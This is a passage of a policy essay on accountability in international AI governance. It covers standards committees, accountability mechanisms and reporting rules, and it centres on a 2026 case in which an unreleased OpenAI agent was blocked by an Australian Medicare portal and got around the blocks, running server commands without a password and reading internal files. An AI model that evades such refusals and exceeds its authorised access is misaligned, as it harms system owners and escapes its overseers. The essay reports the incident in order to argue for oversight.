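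Working language probably matters more than any of these in everyday drafting, because fluent English speakers have an advantage in SC 42's meetings. Countries with different cultures but good English have less trouble than countries with similar cultures but poor English, so the problem is language rather than a clash of values.

### Practices that could help

Translated drafts would help delegates who are less fluent in the working language, but only if they arrived early enough to be used. The comment period could start when the translations are ready. Nobody seems to have measured the effect in an AI committee. The trouble with "forge" in the Malay test suggests that translators also need a short list of terms whose exact meaning matters. Translation costs money and adds weeks, so a committee might limit it to definitions, requirements and disputed clauses.

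Committees could also test definitions before they vote on them. Each delegation would rate the same ten incidents on the proposed severity scale, without seeing the others' ratings. If most delegations gave a data leak a 2 and three gave it a 4, the chair would know which words to discuss. The testing institutes found many of their disagreements in roughly this way, by grading real answers under a common guide.

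The experiments offer some support for asking delegations to state their priorities in writing at the start, since pairs who exchanged information early reached better agreements. The evidence is a correlation, and people who trusted each other may have shared information sooner. A delegate may also refuse to reveal a priority that others could exploit, but a secretariat could collect the statements privately and look for trades. It could also ask every silent delegation directly whether it objects.

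Funding participation has better evidence behind it, since delegations grew when the IPCC met online and nobody had to travel. But delegates in distant time zones still spoke little, so a travel grant or a video link is not enough. SC 42 does most of its work between meetings, so a poorer country would gain more from two years' salary for a specialist than from a few flights. A delegate whose salary depends on a large AI company or a powerful government may hesitate to oppose it. A pooled fund that no single donor controlled would reduce that pressure.

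The case for rotating chairs is weaker. In SC 42, rotation would let countries other than the United States gain experience and shape the agenda. But frequent rotation would waste the kind of knowledge that made David Warrilow so useful at the IPCC. A standards committee could have two co-chairs, as the UN Dialogue does, with overlapping terms so that at least one always knew the procedure.

There is little research on training delegates to notice cultural differences. Imai (2007), in *The Culturally Intelligent Negotiator*, pointed out that no earlier study had directly examined what makes people effective at negotiating across cultures. Brett and Crotty had preliminary evidence that the ability to recognise and adapt to cultural differences predicts behaviour in multicultural settings. This does not show that a short course can teach that ability, and a bad course might teach stereotypes.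 If a committee has little money, a translator would probably be a better use of it.

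## Who can hold these bodies to account

Translators and pooled funds would make a committee fairer, but they wouldn't oblige anyone to explain a bad decision. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens offered a test for whether such an obligation exists. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a minister, court, audit office, parliament or even a journalist.

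The consequences only have to be possible, and they can be informal, such as damage to a career. Another body can also impose them. For example, an audit office usually can't force an agency to change, but it can report waste to a parliament that can. Where no consequence is possible, Bovens thinks the actor is only providing information. Transparency isn't enough either, because publishing a document doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. He also excludes consultation, because it takes place before a decision. By this test, the 1,500 submissions to the UN Dialogue and NIST's rounds of comment gave people a say without making anyone answer to them.

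At the international level, no voters can remove a failing committee. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) identifies seven accountability mechanisms that can work without an election. The table applies them to AI.

| Mechanism | Who imposes it | Example in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors | The White House removed a CAISI director after four days |
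| Supervisory | States that oversee an organisation | The General Assembly could change the UN Dialogue's mandate |
| Fiscal | Funders | Congress could cut CAISI's budget |
| Legal | Courts | A court could rule against a developer |
| Market | Investors and customers | Customers could leave a developer after a breach |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Testing institutes could stop relying on a careless member |
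| Public reputational | Peers and the public | OpenAI apologised to Australians in September 2026 |

Grant and Keohane also distinguish two views of who is entitled to impose a penalty. In a delegation model, those who granted the power can penalize its misuse, and in a participation model, the people affected by the power can. The World Bank faces demands from both the governments that fund it and the poor people affected by its projects, and these groups may want different things. CAISI has a similar problem. It answers to the Commerce Department and Congress, but people in other countries also use the models it tests.

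The participation model is hard to apply across borders because nobody has defined the public that should take part. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could join OPEC's deliberations. They also distinguish accountability from checks and balances. A blocking vote in SC 42 is a check because it stops a decision before it takes effect. Accountability comes afterwards, although fear of it may change what people do beforehand.

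### Where the chain breaks

Most of the operating bodies answer to somebody, but something is missing in each case.

| Body | Who can question it | Possible consequence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST consortium | NIST and Congress | New remit, less money | Members need clearance to publish opinions about its work |
| CAISI | Commerce Department and Congress | Dismissals, budget cuts | The public can't see its assessments |
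| Super Intelligence Force | President and his chief of staff | Dismissal, closure | The groups it consults can't impose a penalty |
| Testing Network | Each member's government | Loss of staff or support | Nobody outside oversees the Network as a whole |
| SC 42 | National standards bodies | A failed vote, loss of a post | People affected by a standard depend on a national body to take up their case |
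| IPCC | Member governments | Refusal to welcome a report | Readers can't see who asked for a deletion |
| AI Safety Report | Governments and reviewers | Refusal to back it | Readers can't see which comments the writers rejected |
| UN Dialogue | General Assembly | New mandate, fewer donations | It takes no decisions that a forum could judge |
| WAICO | Member states | Unreported | Outsiders don't know its voting rules |
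| US-China dialogue | The two leaders | Either side leaves | There is no detailed public text to judge it by |

Grant and Keohane argue that international organisations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states, contrary to what critics of globalisation tend to assume. The table partly supports this. A delegate who loses an argument in SC 42 can at least appeal to published rules and a count of votes. A British company that lost access to Anthropic's models in June had no obvious place to appeal in Washington, because the American government is accountable to American voters.

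In several rows, the missing element is information. A forum that can cut a body's budget can't use that power well if it doesn't know what the body did. The same is true of companies, as Australia found in 2026.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model by having it research medical spending. The agent sent requests to a portal that researchers use for aggregated statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It ran commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

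Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response to the breach from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. By Australian dates, 97 days passed between the breach and the public announcement.

| Period | Days | Who apparently knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody, until OpenAI's review found the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
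| 10 to 24 September | 14 | OpenAI and a growing number of Australian officials |

In June, no authority could have demanded a report on the break-in, because neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, which runs the portal, had noticed it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. CAISI can test OpenAI's unreleased models but has no reported role in monitoring the company's own test runs.

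By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but Australia had no way to make the company report it. Australian law requires many companies to report a ransomware payment within 72 hours (Protiviti, 2026), but nobody had paid a ransom in this case. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify the government, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

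The international bodies could not have required notice either. Australia and the United States both belong to the testing Network, but its members compare methods and don't police companies. SC 42 had not finished its reporting format, and the channel the United States and China announced in September would not have covered Australia.

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September. An aide in the minister's office had suggested getting advice to the Institute "as we will get asked when they were advised", a small example of how expecting questions can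 change what officials do.

The Directorate could examine the Australian server on its own, but it needed OpenAI's help to understand what the agent had been doing. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. There may have been a good reason for this, such as fixing the flaw first, but it also suited the agency, which would face awkward questions of its own.

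Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and ordered a review. His department ran the review with several agencies, including Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Services Australia therefore helped review its own response, among others. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations but not the findings. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, still cited the unpublished report as proof of "really good cybersecurity protections", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

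The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), a more independent reviewer, was available. It had already examined how Services Australia manages cyber incidents, and the agency had accepted ten recommendations.

The parliamentary hearing on 6 October came closest to meeting Bovens's test. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts. The committee questioned him, and its chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". But Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A separate Senate inquiry had also written to him and to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

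A parliamentary committee can embarrass a company but can't fine it. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly automated news summary. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, says OpenAI will face no criminal penalty. When a journalist asked Albanese whether this was because OpenAI had broken no law, he did not answer directly.

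Public pressure had some effect. OpenAI promised to notify victims immediately in future. It was also spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. These efforts were substantial, and no law required them. But OpenAI set their terms itself, and Australians could pressure the company only because it had reported the breach.

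### Promises and laws

The Australian government now wants to make notification compulsory and intends to introduce a bill in 2027. Information Age reports that a planned regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" or refuse independent checks of their models. The recommendations are more cautious than the announcement, since they call for officials to "consider" a reporting duty with a deadline.

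They also ask officials to explore a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company could commit by developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would help where an agent breaks into a system without anyone at the company intending it to. The researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because, he says, the companies are almost too rich to fine. But a manager who fears prison has a stronger reason to keep an incident quiet, so the offence would need to count prompt reporting in the company's favour.

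The European Commission can already enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and has been able to since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay.

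These powers meet every part of Bovens's test, but they might not have covered a European version of the Medicare breach. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, and OpenAI had not released this one. A serious incident under the Act also involves harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights, and OpenAI could have argued that reading some program files caused no such harm.

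Under the White House Accord, companies promised to use an external auditor. Illinois's SB 315 makes audits a legal duty, so a company that dropped one would expose itself to legal action. But an audit only provides information, and whether it leads to accountability depends on who receives the findings and what they can do about them. An auditor who visits on a schedule may also miss a break-in for months. And a state law can't make federal bodies such as CAISI or the Super Intelligence Force answer for their decisions.

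Supporters of voluntary promises can point out that companies have cooperated without being forced. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that his company would report a misaligned agent "within a matter of days, or sooner". That may be true of Anthropic, but OpenAI took 29 days. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty, which weakens the argument that a duty would end their cooperation. Brookings warns that rules limited to technical matters could give companies "the appearance of accountability but without substance". An international standard on reporting would have the same weakness unless national law made it binding.

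### Making companies report and open up

About a day before Albanese announced the Medicare breach, Altman told the UN Security Council that the world needed fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents. Xinhua reports that he also wanted secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share vulnerabilities. Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Amodei proposed compliance checks between states, evaluation systems for frontier models, and a notification system for incidents significant to global security.

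These proposals would probably have treated the Medicare breach in different ways. Services Australia rated its impact as low, so a system limited to global security might have missed it, while a system that classified all incidents could have recorded it at a low level. The broader approach seems better for AI agents, because an agent that gets into a statistics portal could do much more damage elsewhere, and nobody can see a pattern of small incidents unless somebody collects them. Countries would first have to agree on Bengio's common definition so that they count the same things.

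A system linking national regulators to an international secretariat would need a deadline for reporting incidents. Developers could have 72 hours after discovering an incident to tell their national regulator, which would alert the affected country and the secretariat. Under this rule, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. National regulators would have to enforce the deadline with fines, since a standards committee has no authority over a company.

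The main objection is that early reports are often wrong, and that too many could hide the serious ones. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would address much of this. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Governments would also need a contact point with staff on duty, because a report left unread in a public inbox does little good.

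A bigger weakness is that the 72-hour deadline starts at discovery, which gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. It would not have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI found the breach. Regulators would also have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs. The Australian review suggested protecting companies that report promptly. It is reasonable to prevent a report from being used against the company that filed it, but the protection shouldn't excuse the conduct that caused the incident.

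Independent evaluators would need legal access to models and records so that governments did not have to rely on a developer's account or the goodwill of the developer's government. A regulator could enforce this by fining a company that refused or keeping its model off the market. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was attacked by OpenAI's agents in July, went further at the Security Council and suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

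Companies could object that outside access makes it easier to steal a model or learn an attack from its records, which is a good reason to control access. Vetted evaluators could work on the developer's premises and publish their method and general findings while withholding details that would help an attacker. Traces could go only to the victim and the investigator.

For at least 29 days, only people who worked for OpenAI could have told Australia about the breach. Whistleblower protection would let such an employee go to a regulator without losing their job. Countries that joined the system would have to pass a law providing this protection, and national courts would enforce it. The protection should also cover officials, in case a political office softened a finding from CAISI. When a consortium member reports a danger to a regulator, the protection should override the consortium's rule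 on clearing opinion articles.

Employers would worry about leaks of trade secrets or classified information, and about employees with a grudge. The law could limit protection to reports that an employee reasonably believes to be true and that go to an inspector with the right security clearance. If the inspector did nothing, the employee could approach a designated legislative committee. Without this second step, an agency that wanted to avoid embarrassment could suppress the report.

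### Making the bodies themselves answer

These duties would give the public bodies more power over companies, so it would be more important that somebody could question the bodies too. The simplest first step would be to record votes and the reasons for them. This would show who had blocked a point in the testing Network's guidance and in IPCC summaries. The international secretariat could refuse to issue a text until each delegation had explained its vote in writing.

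Diplomats would object that they compromise more easily in private. Putnam's model supports them, since a delegate who has taken a public position at home has less room to concede. The discussions could therefore stay private, with the secretariat publishing only the final votes and reasons after the decision. A delegate willing to block a text should be able to explain why in a paragraph. For security matters, a legislature could receive the full explanation and the public a shorter one.

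Conflict-of-interest rules would address the problem of companies writing the tests their own products must pass. Every expert, auditor and official would declare their employer, investments and recent jobs, and stay out of decisions they stood to gain from. The secretariat would enforce the rules for committees, and national regulators for auditors. The same principle would have kept Services Australia from helping to run the Medicare review, though its staff would still have had to give evidence.

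Strict conflict-of-interest rules could drive out the people who understand frontier models best. These experts could still explain the technology and propose wording for standards, provided they didn't set the pass mark or choose the auditor. Disclosure alone is a weaker remedy. Brookings states that Google and Meta are among its donors, which helps readers judge its argument for enforceable standards, but a company has to meet a binding test even if it knows that the people who wrote it had a conflict of interest.

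Legislatures should oversee both the national coordinating body and the delegates it sends abroad. Otherwise an administration could agree to an important text, or stop publishing test results, without explaining itself to anyone it didn't appoint. A legislature can enforce its requests because it controls funding and makes the law. In Australia, the emails about the Medicare breach came out on 23 November because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them.

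Legislative oversight can be slow and partisan, and few legislators can assess a model evaluation. They could hire technical staff and conduct most reviews of urgent decisions afterward, so that an agency could respond to an incident without waiting for a vote. A small committee with security clearance and members from more than one party could see classified findings. Some secrecy would remain, but the committee would know what the government had withheld from the public.

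National oversight leaves out foreigners. Grant and Keohane warn that stronger democracy within states can work against people beyond their borders, and an American committee might accept a test that protected only Americans. States outside the joined system therefore need a way to complain. For example, three independent reviewers could hear a state's case and require the responsible body to publish a reply within 60 days. The founding agreement would have to require members to answer, and a member that refused could lose its vote until it complied.

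Members might fear a stream of political complaints from states that had accepted no duties. The reviewers could restrict complaints to states that showed a specific harm to their people or systems, which would avoid the OPEC problem. They could send a decision back for reconsideration but not rewrite it. This authority is limited, and a powerful member might repeat its decision, but it would then have to defend that decision to a country that currently has no right to an answer.

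The last arrangement is a fixed schedule for review. Tests for frontier models become outdated quickly, and a committee may keep an outdated one because changing it would take work. Temporary bodies create a different problem, since the Force may no longer exist when its advice turns out to be wrong. Reviewers from outside the committee could examine each test every year and the whole system every three years. If the members then failed to act, the secretariat would have to put the reviewers' recommendations to a vote.

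Regular reviews would give companies and governments repeated chances to weaken rules they had failed to stop, so an existing limit should stay in force until its replacement passes. The reviewers should also be able to tighten a test temporarily if models are getting around it, because waiting for full agreement would favour whichever member gained from delay.
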